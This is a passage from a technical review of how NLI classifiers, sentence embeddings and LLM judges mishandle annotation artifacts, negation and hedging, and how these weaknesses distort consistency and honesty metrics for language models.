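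These numbers show that the cues exist, but a classifier that sees both sentences might not rely on them. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only program got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full classifiers scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The hard pairs may also be difficult in other ways, which could account for some of the gap.

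Liu and colleagues used a stricter split, in which a pair is hard only if every known cue in the hypothesis points to a wrong label. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 95.2% on MultiNLI's easy pairs and 75.0% on the hard ones. Better pretraining narrowed this gap in BERT's successor, RoBERTa, which scored 96.5% and 81.4%.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a shortcut that involves both sentences, in which a classifier assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. This usually works in MultiNLI, where they found 2,158 pairs that fit the rule and only 261 that break it. It fails on pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

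Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs built from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. Four classifiers trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right on the first half. On the second half, most scores were below 10%, although random guessing would score 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, was wrong on every pair that swaps the subject and object. Crowd workers were right 76% of the time and linguists 97%, so the sentences weren't too hard for people. The crowd workers did about equally well on both halves.

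Unlike the negation cue, which can lower a consistency score, this shortcut can raise it. Semantic entropy groups two answers together if each entails the other. "The user corrected the assistant" and "The assistant corrected the user" contain the same words, so a classifier that follows the overlap rule would predict entailment in both directions. The metric would then count them as one meaning despite the disagreement.

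The two shortcuts can also reinforce each other. Of the 261 exceptions in MultiNLI, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can label these correctly by treating the negation as a sign of contradiction, without learning that overlapping words can be misleading.

### Audits of trained classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, checked whether classifiers actually depend on such cues by removing them. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and then proceeded as follows:

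1. A language model reads unlabelled pairs and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small test that a computer can run on any pair.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. Another language model rewrites pairs to remove a pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences, and a third checks the result.
4. The researchers compare the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit.

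If the relationship hasn't changed but the probability falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern. This happened for nine of ten patterns with BERT and six with RoBERTa. The patterns included word overlap and negation. The same procedure found no such reliance in sentiment classifiers, so it doesn't always produce a positive result. However, the edits often removed several patterns at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed.

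Ravuru and Srivastava found that RoBERTa was not affected by the contradiction patterns that BERT relied on, although both were trained on the same pairs. A biased dataset therefore does not bias every classifier in the same way. The DeBERTa classifiers that many consistency metrics use are newer than both models and were not part of this audit.

Entailment scores have had a related problem in evaluations of social bias. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) compared several ways to turn entailment probabilities into a bias score and found that most correlated poorly with each other. The scores also changed with the exact wording of the comparison sentences. Scores based on the probabilities of individual words had the same weakness, so replacing entailment with another automatic measure would not necessarily help.

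### Sentence pairs written by language models

Language models can write data with stronger artifacts than crowd workers do, even though models don't get bored or hurried. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 96% of the time on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses for the same premises.

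The models used certain phrases far more often than people do. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Mistral used "not" in about 8,000 hypotheses, of which 94% were contradictions, while 98% of its hypotheses with "may" or "could" were neutral. Some of the patterns also appear in human-written hypotheses. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses alone scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than its score on human text.

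Wrong labels don't explain this result. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs per dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, a slightly higher rate than for SNLI. These models are several generations old, and a newer one might vary its wording more. But the prompt gave the models the same task as the crowd workers, and nobody filtered the output. Anyone who trains a judge on synthetic contradictions should run the hypothesis-only audit on them first, since it needs only a simple classifier.

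### Attempts to remove the artifacts

Deleting the easy pairs as a remedy can backfire. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in entailed and neutral pairs, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Liu and colleagues went further and removed pairs with any strongly predictive phrase. For one older classifier trained on MultiNLI, this raised accuracy on hard pairs from 54.4% to 59.7% but lowered overall accuracy from 70.4% to 67.5%.

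Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, kept all the pairs but gave them different weights in training:

w = 1 / P(y | h)

Here P(y | h) is the probability that a hypothesis-only classifier gives to the correct label *y* after reading the hypothesis *h*. If the hypothesis makes the label obvious and the probability is 0.95, the pair gets a weight of 1.05. If the hypothesis suggests a wrong label and the probability is 0.10, the weight is 10. In practice, the formula was smoothed so that a few pairs with tiny probabilities wouldn't dominate.

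With a setting that removed most of the bias, accuracy on MultiNLI's familiar genres fell from 76.2% to 66.7%. On JOCI, a dataset where MultiNLI's cues tend to point to the wrong label, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.6%. Part of the original MultiNLI score came from cues that only help on data written in the same way. Applying a classifier to chatbot answers is more like the JOCI test, although 48.6% is still a poor result for a three-way choice.

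In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected new data instead. Workers received a passage and a target label and tried to write a hypothesis that a classifier would get wrong. They saw its prediction after each attempt and could try again. Other people checked the successful attempts, and the researchers trained a stronger classifier for the next round. After three rounds they had 163,000 training pairs, known as ANLI.

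Cues learned from SNLI and MultiNLI did not help on ANLI. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on those two datasets scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI's three rounds, no better than chance. When its training data included ANLI, it scored between 43% and 50%, so ANLI has artifacts too. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that its contradictions may still contain more negation. Adding ANLI to the training data of a RoBERTa classifier that sees both premise and hypothesis barely changed its accuracy on SNLI's hard pairs (84.5% to 84.7%) or on a stress test with added negation (about 62% with or without ANLI), though it helped a lot with numerical reasoning. Most of the progress on SNLI's hard pairs since 2018 seems to have come from better pretrained models.

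Training on more targeted data can fix a known weakness. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, most of their classifiers did very well on HANS. This learning carried over only partly to sentence types they had left out of the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava used their verified patterns to rebalance the training data, which raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points.

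Román Jaimes used GPT-5-mini to rewrite premises so that the same hypothesis would need a different label. A phrase such as "nobody is" then appears equally often with two labels, so it no longer reveals the answer. The share of pairs for which a small classifier labelled both the original and the rewritten version correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. This is promising, and a better use of a language model than asking it to write contradictions from scratch. However, the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs and targeted some of the same phrases, so the gain might be smaller on other text.

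The DeBERTa classifiers used to compute the semantic entropy and non-contradiction scores described earlier were trained on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so evaluators who use them don't benefit from these corrections.

### Denials in a model's answers about itself

Language models often describe what they cannot or do not do, as in "The assistant does not have any memory of earlier chats." This sentence contains the pattern "does not … any" with one word in the gap. In MultiNLI, 91.9% of the hypotheses with this pattern are contradictions, according to Liu and colleagues. A candid description of a model's limits can therefore contain cues that a classifier may have learned to associate with contradiction. A classifier that relies on these cues will report false contradictions and make an honest model look inconsistent. This is an inference from the training data, since none of the audits above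 tested statements that a model makes about itself.

The damage a cue does also depends on the metric. In an invented example, a classifier compares two compatible answers and gives raw scores of 0.6 for entailment, 4.0 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction. Suppose a "never" in the second answer adds 1 to the contradiction score. Under the full softmax, the probability of contradiction rises from 2% to 5%, which hardly matters. Under the *SelfCheckGPT* formula, which ignores the neutral score, it rises from 0.38 to 0.62 and crosses a threshold of 0.5. Running the classifier in both directions doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer with "never" is still the hypothesis in one of the two runs.

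Comparisons between models could be affected most. One model might say "I can only see this conversation" and another "I have no access to other conversations and never store them". Both may be equally honest and stable, but the second uses more negation in each answer. Training a model to be open about its limits could then lower its consistency score.

The effect may be smaller in practice, because RoBERTa's results in the 2026 audit suggest that a stronger classifier can learn from MultiNLI without depending on its contradiction cues. DeBERTa may well behave the same way. LLM judges learn from far more than NLI pairs, so these audits provide little evidence about them.

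## Controlled tests with negated and hedged sentences

Minimal pairs directly test how a particular judge behaves, whereas audits of training data only show which shortcuts it could have learned. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one controlled feature. For example, "The assistant keeps this chat" and "The assistant does not keep this chat" differ only in negation. If a metric rates these two sentences as agreeing, it is failing to use the negation, because nothing else differs.

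One such pair isn't enough, since a program that reports a contradiction whenever it sees "not" would pass. A useful test set also needs compatible pairs that contain a negation, such as "The assistant deletes this chat" and "The assistant does not keep this chat", and contradictory pairs that don't, such as "The assistant keeps this chat" and "The assistant deletes this chat". The compatible pairs measure specificity, and the contradictory pairs measure sensitivity.

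### Negation and antonyms in NLI judges

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, first read 100 mistakes that the best sentence encoder of the time had made on MultiNLI. In 13% of them, a strong negation word had led the model to predict a contradiction between compatible sentences. For example, one sentence said that enthusiasm for a Broadway show "dwindles" and the other that people no longer attended it enthusiastically. In another 5%, the model missed a contradiction because the contradiction depended on an antonym. For example, it predicted that "Have her show it" entails "Thorn told her to hide it".

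They then built larger tests for each kind of mistake. For antonyms, they replaced one word of a MultiNLI sentence with its opposite and paired the result with the original, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". On genres seen in training, the best of six classifiers labelled 36.4% of these pairs correctly and the worst 6.3%. Random guessing would get 33%. About 86% of the errors were false entailments, which fits the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues later measured with HANS. The classifiers also seem to have memorized particular opposites. Of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst classifier recognized, 89.8% had appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57.2% of those both missed.

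Naik and colleagues tested negation by adding "and false is not true" to the end of each hypothesis. The addition doesn't change the meaning, so the correct label stays the same, but accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points on average. The classifiers predicted "neutral" more often. False contradictions didn't become more common, although a reader might expect that from the word "not".

A companion test that added "and true is true" also cut accuracy, by about 17 points on average for the familiar genres. Most of the drop in the negation test therefore came from the extra words, and perhaps six points came from the negative wording. This stress test adds little to the evidence that negation pushes classifiers towards contradiction, which comes from the 100 mistakes and the audits of training data.

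Training on the negation test's added clause didn't solve the problem. When Naik and colleagues added that clause to a copy of every training pair, one simple classifier recovered to 68.9% on the test, but it fell back to 49.0% when the test clause was changed to "green is not red". All six of their classifiers are older than BERT, but Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa classifiers also did poorly on the original negation test.

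### When "not" applies to only part of a sentence

In "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", the "not" applies only to the opening phrase, so she did feel betrayed. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) introduces NaN-NLI, a test set based on 48 premises, mostly of this kind, from a reference grammar of English. Truong and colleagues wrote 258 sentence pairs by making small edits to these premises. Two annotators labelled the pairs and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

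A RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.862 on MultiNLI pairs containing negation, but 0.580 on NaN-NLI. It labeled every hypothesis correctly for only 12 of the 48 NaN-NLI premises. On the MultiNLI pairs it did best on contradictions, while on NaN-NLI it mostly erred by predicting entailment. The same judge can therefore predict contradiction too often for some negated sentences and too rarely for others.

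Truong and colleagues trained the classifier further on negated pairs, but its score rose only to 0.629. After this training, the classifier still labeled "I found his story not wholly convincing" as entailing "I found his story wholly not convincing", although the first expresses mild doubt and the second complete rejection. Phrases that combine "not" with a quantifier, such as "not all" or "not many", were the hardest, with an error rate of 56%. The classifier made no errors on sentences like "They are leaving not on Friday but on Saturday". The error rate for each construction is based on few examples, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

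Partial negation is common in careful statements about behaviour. "I do not always refuse such requests" means the speaker sometimes refuses, but a judge that misreads the scope of the negation could take it for "I never refuse such requests". Depending on the other answer, the evaluator would then either see a contradiction that isn't there or miss a real one.

Large language models have improved a lot on this kind of sentence. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 on NaN-NLI. It scored 46.9%, while always answering "contradiction" would have scored 45.3%. Its successor InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions, scored 64.7%, or 68.2% when the prompt mentioned that the question involved negation. ChatGPT did well on hard examples in a small informal test, and the researchers warned that their findings might not hold for newer models.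 By 2026 these scores are mostly of historical interest. The RoBERTa results remain more relevant because many NLI judges in use date from about the same period.

### Why embeddings place opposites close together

Embedding models learn what words mean from the contexts they appear in. "Hot" and "cold" both fit in "The water is too … to swim in", so a model that learns to predict words from context gives them similar vectors. The sentences "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" also get similar vectors, because they appear in similar conversations and share most of their words. If the encoder averages its token vectors, "not" has little effect on the result in a long sentence.

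*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this effect. MPNet, a widely used sentence encoder, gives "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". A consistency metric based on these scores would rate the contradiction as closer agreement than the emphatic restatement.

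Newer encoders have the same weakness. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a simple negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated as almost identical in meaning. Eight of nine models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. For example, bge-base gave the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96. By these scores, a language model that rewords the same claim would look less consistent than one that repeats the claim word for word but sometimes inserts "not".

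Cao also ran the comparison on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 (different topics) to 1 (equivalent):

- For pairs that people rated below 0.2, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 99.27% of cases.
- For pairs rated from 0.6 to 0.8, this happened in 51.57% of cases, about as often as a coin toss.
- For pairs rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in 77.25% of cases, so the negation still matched or beat a near-paraphrase in almost a quarter.

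The result for unrelated pairs is reasonable if the aim is to find texts on the same topic. Pairs that share a topic also score higher on the human rating scale, and Cao argues that encoders rank topic and sentence structure above negation. But a consistency metric should not score two compatible statements about different things lower than a statement and its denial. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the scores for negations overlap with those for paraphrases. Thresholds also don't transfer between encoders. The E5 models gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to the pairs that people considered unrelated.

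*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) tests two edits to a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available". Under SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, the similarity to the original was 0.96 with "may very well be available" and 0.98 with "may not be available". Oddly, the negation moved the sentence less than a slight strengthening did. But the example is weaker than it looks, because funding that may be available also may not be, so the original and its negated version don't contradict each other. "Will" and "will not" would have been a cleaner test.

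The same researchers also ran a larger experiment that is more relevant to long texts. A language model rewrote the second of two neighbouring sentences from US federal regulations, either keeping its meaning or changing it substantially, often to the opposite. A search that embedded each pair of sentences as one text and compared the embeddings by cosine missed 25% of the changed cases it classified. When Kersting and colleagues instead used cosine to compare the step from the first sentence's vector to the second's, the search missed 7%. The two methods used different thresholds and accepted different cases, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the gap suggests that unchanged text around a negation helps to hide it, and that evaluators who use embeddings should compare short claims instead of whole answers.

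### Three labels and a change of confidence

Hedges (expressions such as "probably" that weaken commitment to a claim) cause a different problem, which even a perfect classifier would have. Suppose a model first answers "X", where X stands for "The assistant keeps this chat", and gives one of the replies below when asked again. The table assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes and that "probably X" follows from X.

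| Second answer | Labels in the two directions | Contradiction? | Same group in semantic entropy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Entailment, entailment | No | Yes |
| Probably X | Entailment, neutral | No | No |
| I am not sure that X | Neutral, neutral | No | No |
| Not X | Contradiction, contradiction | Yes | No |

The speaker's confidence in X falls steadily down the table, but none of the metrics reflects this decline. A contradiction rate scores the first three answers the same, so a model can go from certainty to open doubt without changing its score. Semantic entropy treats the last three the same, so adding "probably" is penalized as much as completely reversing the answer. A reply about the weather would also get two neutral labels, so the labels can't distinguish doubt about X from a change of subject.

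It is debatable whether "I am not sure that X" should count as contradicting "X". The two answers are compatible as statements about the world, because the assistant can keep the chat while the speaker is unsure whether it does. But they conflict as reports of one speaker's beliefs at one moment, since nobody can sincerely assert X outright and also be unsure of it. Honesty concerns beliefs, which favours counting the pair as a contradiction. However, a metric with only three labels would then treat the expression of doubt as a flat denial, so a model that openly admits doubt in some of its answers would get the same score as one that says yes to some users and no to others. If the metric doesn't count the pair as a contradiction, it ignores the change in expressed confidence.

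Embedding similarity is a continuous score, so it could in principle place "probably X" between X and its denial. In the global warming example, however, MPNet scored "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real" at 0.72, lower than the 0.81 for calling it a hoax.

An evaluator could instead convert each hedge into a probability and compare the numbers, but this assumes that hedges reflect the speaker's confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research showing that speakers also hedge to be polite, particularly towards someone of higher status, and strengthen claims to persuade. For example, someone who is certain that you misunderstood a paragraph can still say, "You might have misunderstood this paragraph."

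Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether language models use hedges consistently by their own standards. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences containing it. If a model says "I think" in three sentences and its confidence in them is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average for "I think" is 0.8. They then checked how well these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

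Across 13 models and 11 datasets, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Each model's hedges ranked in a fairly similar order across datasets, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than which hedge it uses, and comparing hedges makes more sense within one kind of question than across many.

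Their measure of confidence is itself a consistency metric. They sample further responses and ask an LLM judge whether each one contradicts the sentence:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting responses / all further responses)

A judge that mistakes hedging for contradiction distorts the confidence scores. Suppose nine of ten responses say X plainly, one says "I am not sure that X", and the judge labels the hedged response as contradicting the others. The hedged response conflicts with all nine others and gets a confidence of 0, while each plain response conflicts with one of nine and gets 0.89. Hedging would then look like an excellent signal of low confidence, purely because the judge misclassified it.

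### LLM judges that mark down hedged answers

A hedge can affect an LLM judge's verdict even when the judge is instructed to assess only correctness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to measure this. It uses answers that people had already marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o added common phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to these answers, and people checked the results. The added phrases left the facts unchanged, so a judge should give the same verdict with or without them.

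When given a reference answer, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form but only 73.7% after hedging. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller judge, went from accepting 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers with hedging (88.5%) than without (86.5%). When judges instead had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, hedging the correct one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 93.3% to 88.3%. A judge's robustness to hedging on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness on another.

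The largest effect appeared when Llama-3-70B compared the outputs of GPT-4o with those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's outputs in 58.6% of cases, but in only 22.8% after hedges were added to GPT-4o's outputs alone. A leaderboard built on this judge would therefore rank GPT-4o below GPT-3.5-turbo because GPT-4o's outputs expressed doubt.

Hedging barely affected human judges, whose accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. However, they only had to mark each reply as right or wrong using a reference answer, whereas the contest asked which of two outputs was better. A reader might reasonably prefer a correct answer without needless doubt, so some of the drop to 22.8% could be a legitimate style preference. The drop from 92.7% to 73.7% is harder to justify, because the judge could check the facts against the reference.

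The EMBER judges are at least two years old, and whether current ones penalize hedging as heavily is unknown. Larger judges were generally less affected, which is some reason to expect improvement. The tests also measure correctness and preference rather than consistency, so a judge that marks a hedged answer as wrong might still rate it as consistent with the unhedged version. Evaluators can easily check this by adding hedges to some of their own consistent answers and having the judge compare them with the originals.

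### Contradictions that come from a shifted qualifier

Real contradictions are often less obvious than a missing "not". A model might first say "I never keep conversations" and later "I don't normally keep conversations". The first statement entails the second, and the second is neutral towards the first, so even a perfect NLI judge reports no contradiction. But "normally" suggests that there are exceptions, so a user who relied on "never" has good reason to feel misled. NLI labels don't cover this kind of implication.

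Older classifiers often miss even strict contradictions created by a changed qualifier. In more than half of the NaN-NLI pairs, negation interacts with a quantity, and on those pairs the best classifier's F1 score fell from 0.629 to 0.486. For example, it labeled "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake" as entailing "More than three of them made the mistake".

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests current LLM judges on flaws of this subtler kind. It uses pairs of conversations about the same document, written by GPT-5.5, in which one conversation has a single flaw in one turn. The seven types of flaw include self-contradiction, defined as a later turn that contradicts an earlier correct claim "by shifting a qualifier or reframing". To get credit, a judge must pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. This is stricter than most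 tests, in which a judge can be right for the wrong reason.

The 21 judges differed widely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first. The ranking combines all seven flaws, so it is only indirect evidence about shifted qualifiers. Weaker judges overreported "evasion", which includes hedging around the central claim, by up to 41.6 percentage points above its true share. The strongest judge was within two points of the true share for every type. A weak judge asked why two answers differ may therefore wrongly report that the model dodged the question.

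Tang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge on conversations it had generated and checked itself, but seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 generated them, while Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. A test set written by the judge's own model will make the judge look more accurate than it is. Tang and colleagues then tried four improved prompts for Opus 4.7, including ones with decision rules and step-by-step reasoning. None made it as accurate as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, so switching to the older model would have helped more than rewriting the prompt.

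### Repairs to embeddings and their costs

Researchers can train an encoder to push negations away. For *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, GPT-3.5 rewrote each of tens of thousands of ordinary sentences in six ways, four with different kinds of negation and two with hedges. After filtering, this gave 248,000 triples of an original, a hedged version and a negated version, a dataset called HedgeTriple. The researchers then continued training MPNet on it to minimize, for each original,

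loss = −log [exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻))]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the original sentence and its hedged version, and each s⁻ is the cosine similarity between the original and a negated version. With one negation, similarities of 0.80 for the hedge and 0.90 for the negation give a loss of 0.74. Changing them to 0.85 and 0.40 lowers the loss to 0.49, so training makes the hedge more similar to the original and the negation less similar.

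The resulting encoder, HedgeMPNet, puts the global warming sentences in a sensible order. "There is no doubt" scores 0.85, "There is not enough evidence" 0.58 and "hoax" 0.39. The broader results show a trade-off:

| Test | MPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (searches that differ by a negation) | 8.10 | 40.56 |
| M3-Counterfactual (altered biomedical statements) | 16.20 | 47.34 |
| General classification | 65.07 | 69.74 |
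| General sentence similarity | 80.28 | 77.49 |
| General retrieval | 43.10 | 35.75 |
| General clustering | 43.69 | 36.88 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.79 | 57.14 |

NevIR's scoring explains how MPNet could do worse than chance. Each item has two search queries that differ by a negation, and two documents, one for each query. An encoder gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. An encoder that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times, so it always gets one query wrong and earns no credit. MPNet's 8.10% is therefore a sign that it systematically misses negation. HedgeMPNet's 40.56% is a real improvement, but most items are still wrong.

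The lost retrieval performance may not matter much to an evaluator who only compares answers to the same question. Sentence similarity, where the loss was smaller, is more relevant to a consistency metric. More training on HedgeTriple further improved the handling of negation but also further reduced general ability, and Truong and colleagues found the best balance at around 150,000 examples.

The treatment of hedges is a bigger concern for honesty evaluations. The training rewards the encoder for treating "I will probably go to school" as similar in meaning to "I will go to school." This is helpful if the evaluator wants to ignore small changes in confidence, but harmful if the evaluation should detect them. The benchmarks can't show how well the encoder handles hedges because, as the researchers acknowledge, none of them measures hedging explicitly.

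Cao's repair leaves the encoder unchanged. A cosine similarity is a sum of contributions, one from each dimension of the vectors. Using sentences with a paraphrase and a negation, Cao calculates how much each dimension *k* helps to rate the paraphrase above the negation, and calls the average *v̄ₖ*. Dimensions that help more get a larger weight:

wₖ = exp(a·v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a·v̄ⱼ)

The setting *a* controls how strongly the weights favour negation over general meaning. Cao reports significant gains on both simple and complex negation. The original vectors remain available for other tasks, so general performance does not suffer. But users of the method must know which comparisons need the special weights, and a consistency check needs sensitivity to both topic and negation in every comparison.

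### From sentence pairs to real answers

Minimal pairs show how a metric reacts to a feature but not how often that feature occurs. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 40% of compatible pairs with a partial negation and 5% of other compatible pairs. If 2% of an evaluation's compatible pairs contain a partial negation, the judge wrongly flags 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.7% of all compatible pairs. If 30% do, it wrongly flags 15.5%. The minimal-pair results are the same in both cases, so an evaluator also has to count how often difficult constructions appear in the model's answers.

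Test sets made by inserting or replacing words also leave out much of the language they are meant to represent. Truong and colleagues point to the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses a lot of doubt without any hedge words. Automatic edits can also go wrong, as when GPT-3.5 shortened a report of 400 deaths, which officials disputed, to "400 were not dead", which doesn't contradict the report. The researchers removed such cases by discarding rewrites that differed too much from the original, but this filter also removes contradictions worded differently from the original.

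These limits can make a metric look worse or better than it would be in practice. Models that contradict themselves rarely repeat a sentence with "not" added. One answer might be "No, I can't see earlier chats" and the other "Yes, we spoke last week about your thesis". An embedding model that ignores negation could still separate these two, because only one mentions a thesis. That would be luck, because the same sort of difference would also lead it to separate "Yes, we spoke about your thesis" from "Yes, we spoke about your holiday", which may both be true.

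## Tests on dialogue and machine-written text

Inserting a "not" into a sentence is an artificial test, so researchers have also tried comparison methods on real conversations and model-written answers. The main difficulty is domain shift, a difference between the text used to train or test a metric and the text an evaluator applies it to. For example, an honesty evaluation may use a classifier trained on photo captions, mostly short descriptions of people and dogs, to compare "nah, don't really keep track of that stuff" with an answer containing four paragraphs and a bulleted list.

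### From captions to conversation

Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, measured this shift directly. Their Dialogue NLI dataset comes from conversations in which each speaker plays a character described by a few sentences. Annotators reduced the main fact in a sentence to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog). The researchers labelled two sentences with the same triple as entailment, and two with conflicting triples, such as liking and disliking cooking, as contradiction. For the cleanest test set, three more people labelled each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs where at least two of them agreed with the original label.

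A classifier trained on SNLI's captions correctly labelled only 47.0% of the sentence pairs from Dialogue NLI, 12 points better than always guessing the most common label. The same kind of classifier scored 90.0% after training on Dialogue NLI. A hypothesis-only baseline, which used only the second sentence of each pair, scored 51.5%, but it had also trained on Dialogue NLI and could learn patterns in that dataset.

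Some of its errors may reflect a different definition of contradiction. Welleck and colleagues also count two statements as contradictory if the same character is unlikely to say both, such as looking forward to a basketball game and not liking to attend sporting events. This is reasonable for a chatbot that has to stay in character, but an honesty evaluator would want a stricter definition, since a person can dislike most sporting events and still look forward to one.

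### Contradictions in chatbot conversations

Two years later, *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) tested transfer to contradictions between turns of a conversation. Crowd workers continued existing dialogues so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. The dataset, DECODE, has 17,713 such dialogues, and three other people confirmed the contradiction in each dialogue used for testing. A separate test set contains conversations between people and the chatbots of the time.

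The detector compares the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker and takes the highest contradiction probability. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa classifiers that differ only in their training data, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Dialogues written by people | Conversations with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 77.4% | 73.2% |
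| Dialogue NLI | 76.5% | 75.3% |
| ANLI (third round) | 81.6% | 70.5% |
| DECODE | 93.2% | 84.7% |

Training on Dialogue NLI helped surprisingly little, even though the dataset comes from conversations. It consists of statements about personal facts, while DECODE's contradictions can concern any topic. The classifier trained on SNLI and MultiNLI also often gave the right answer for the wrong reason. When it also had to identify the earlier messages involved, its score fell to 47.7%, while the classifier trained on DECODE scored 80.9%.

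A model trained on dialogue can still learn artifacts of its training data. A version that read the whole conversation did better than the version that compares messages in pairs on the human-written test set (96.9%), but much worse on the chatbot conversations (70.0%). Nie and colleagues then deleted the earlier messages that the last one contradicted, so that no contradiction remained. The whole-conversation version was right on only 34.4% of these dialogues, compared with 78.4% for the pairwise version. It had apparently learned to recognize how crowd workers write when they are trying to contradict someone.

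The test sets also contain equal numbers of contradictory and consistent dialogues, unlike real conversations. In all the original chatbot conversations, only about 4% of messages were contradictions. The best detector found 74% of them, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictions. This is close to the invented example in the first section, where nearly three-quarters of a good judge's flags were false because the errors were rare.

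A further experiment shows the risk of training or selecting models with a consistency score. The researchers had a chatbot produce many candidate replies and used the detector to pick one it didn't flag. The share of flagged replies fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that people judged contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%, and the detector missed most of the contradictions that remained.

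These chatbots are obsolete and RoBERTa is no longer a leading language model, but the training data has changed much less. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a recent benchmark of hallucination detectors, runs its *SelfCheckGPT* test with a RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI. Newer dialogue datasets cover errors that can't occur in captions. For example, *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes CDConv, a Chinese dataset with a separate category for role confusion.

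### How much context a judge needs

LLM judges can use more context than an NLI classifier, and their performance seems to depend on it. *VISTA* (2025) checks a conversation turn by turn and keeps a list of the claims it has already verified. On 250 contradictory and 250 consistent dialogues, adding the conversation raised the F1 score by 9.3 points with GPT-4o as the judge and by 61.2 points with GPT-5. Most of the gain came from detecting contradictions that the judges had previously missed. Even a strong model may miss a contradiction without the context that shows what the statements refer to.

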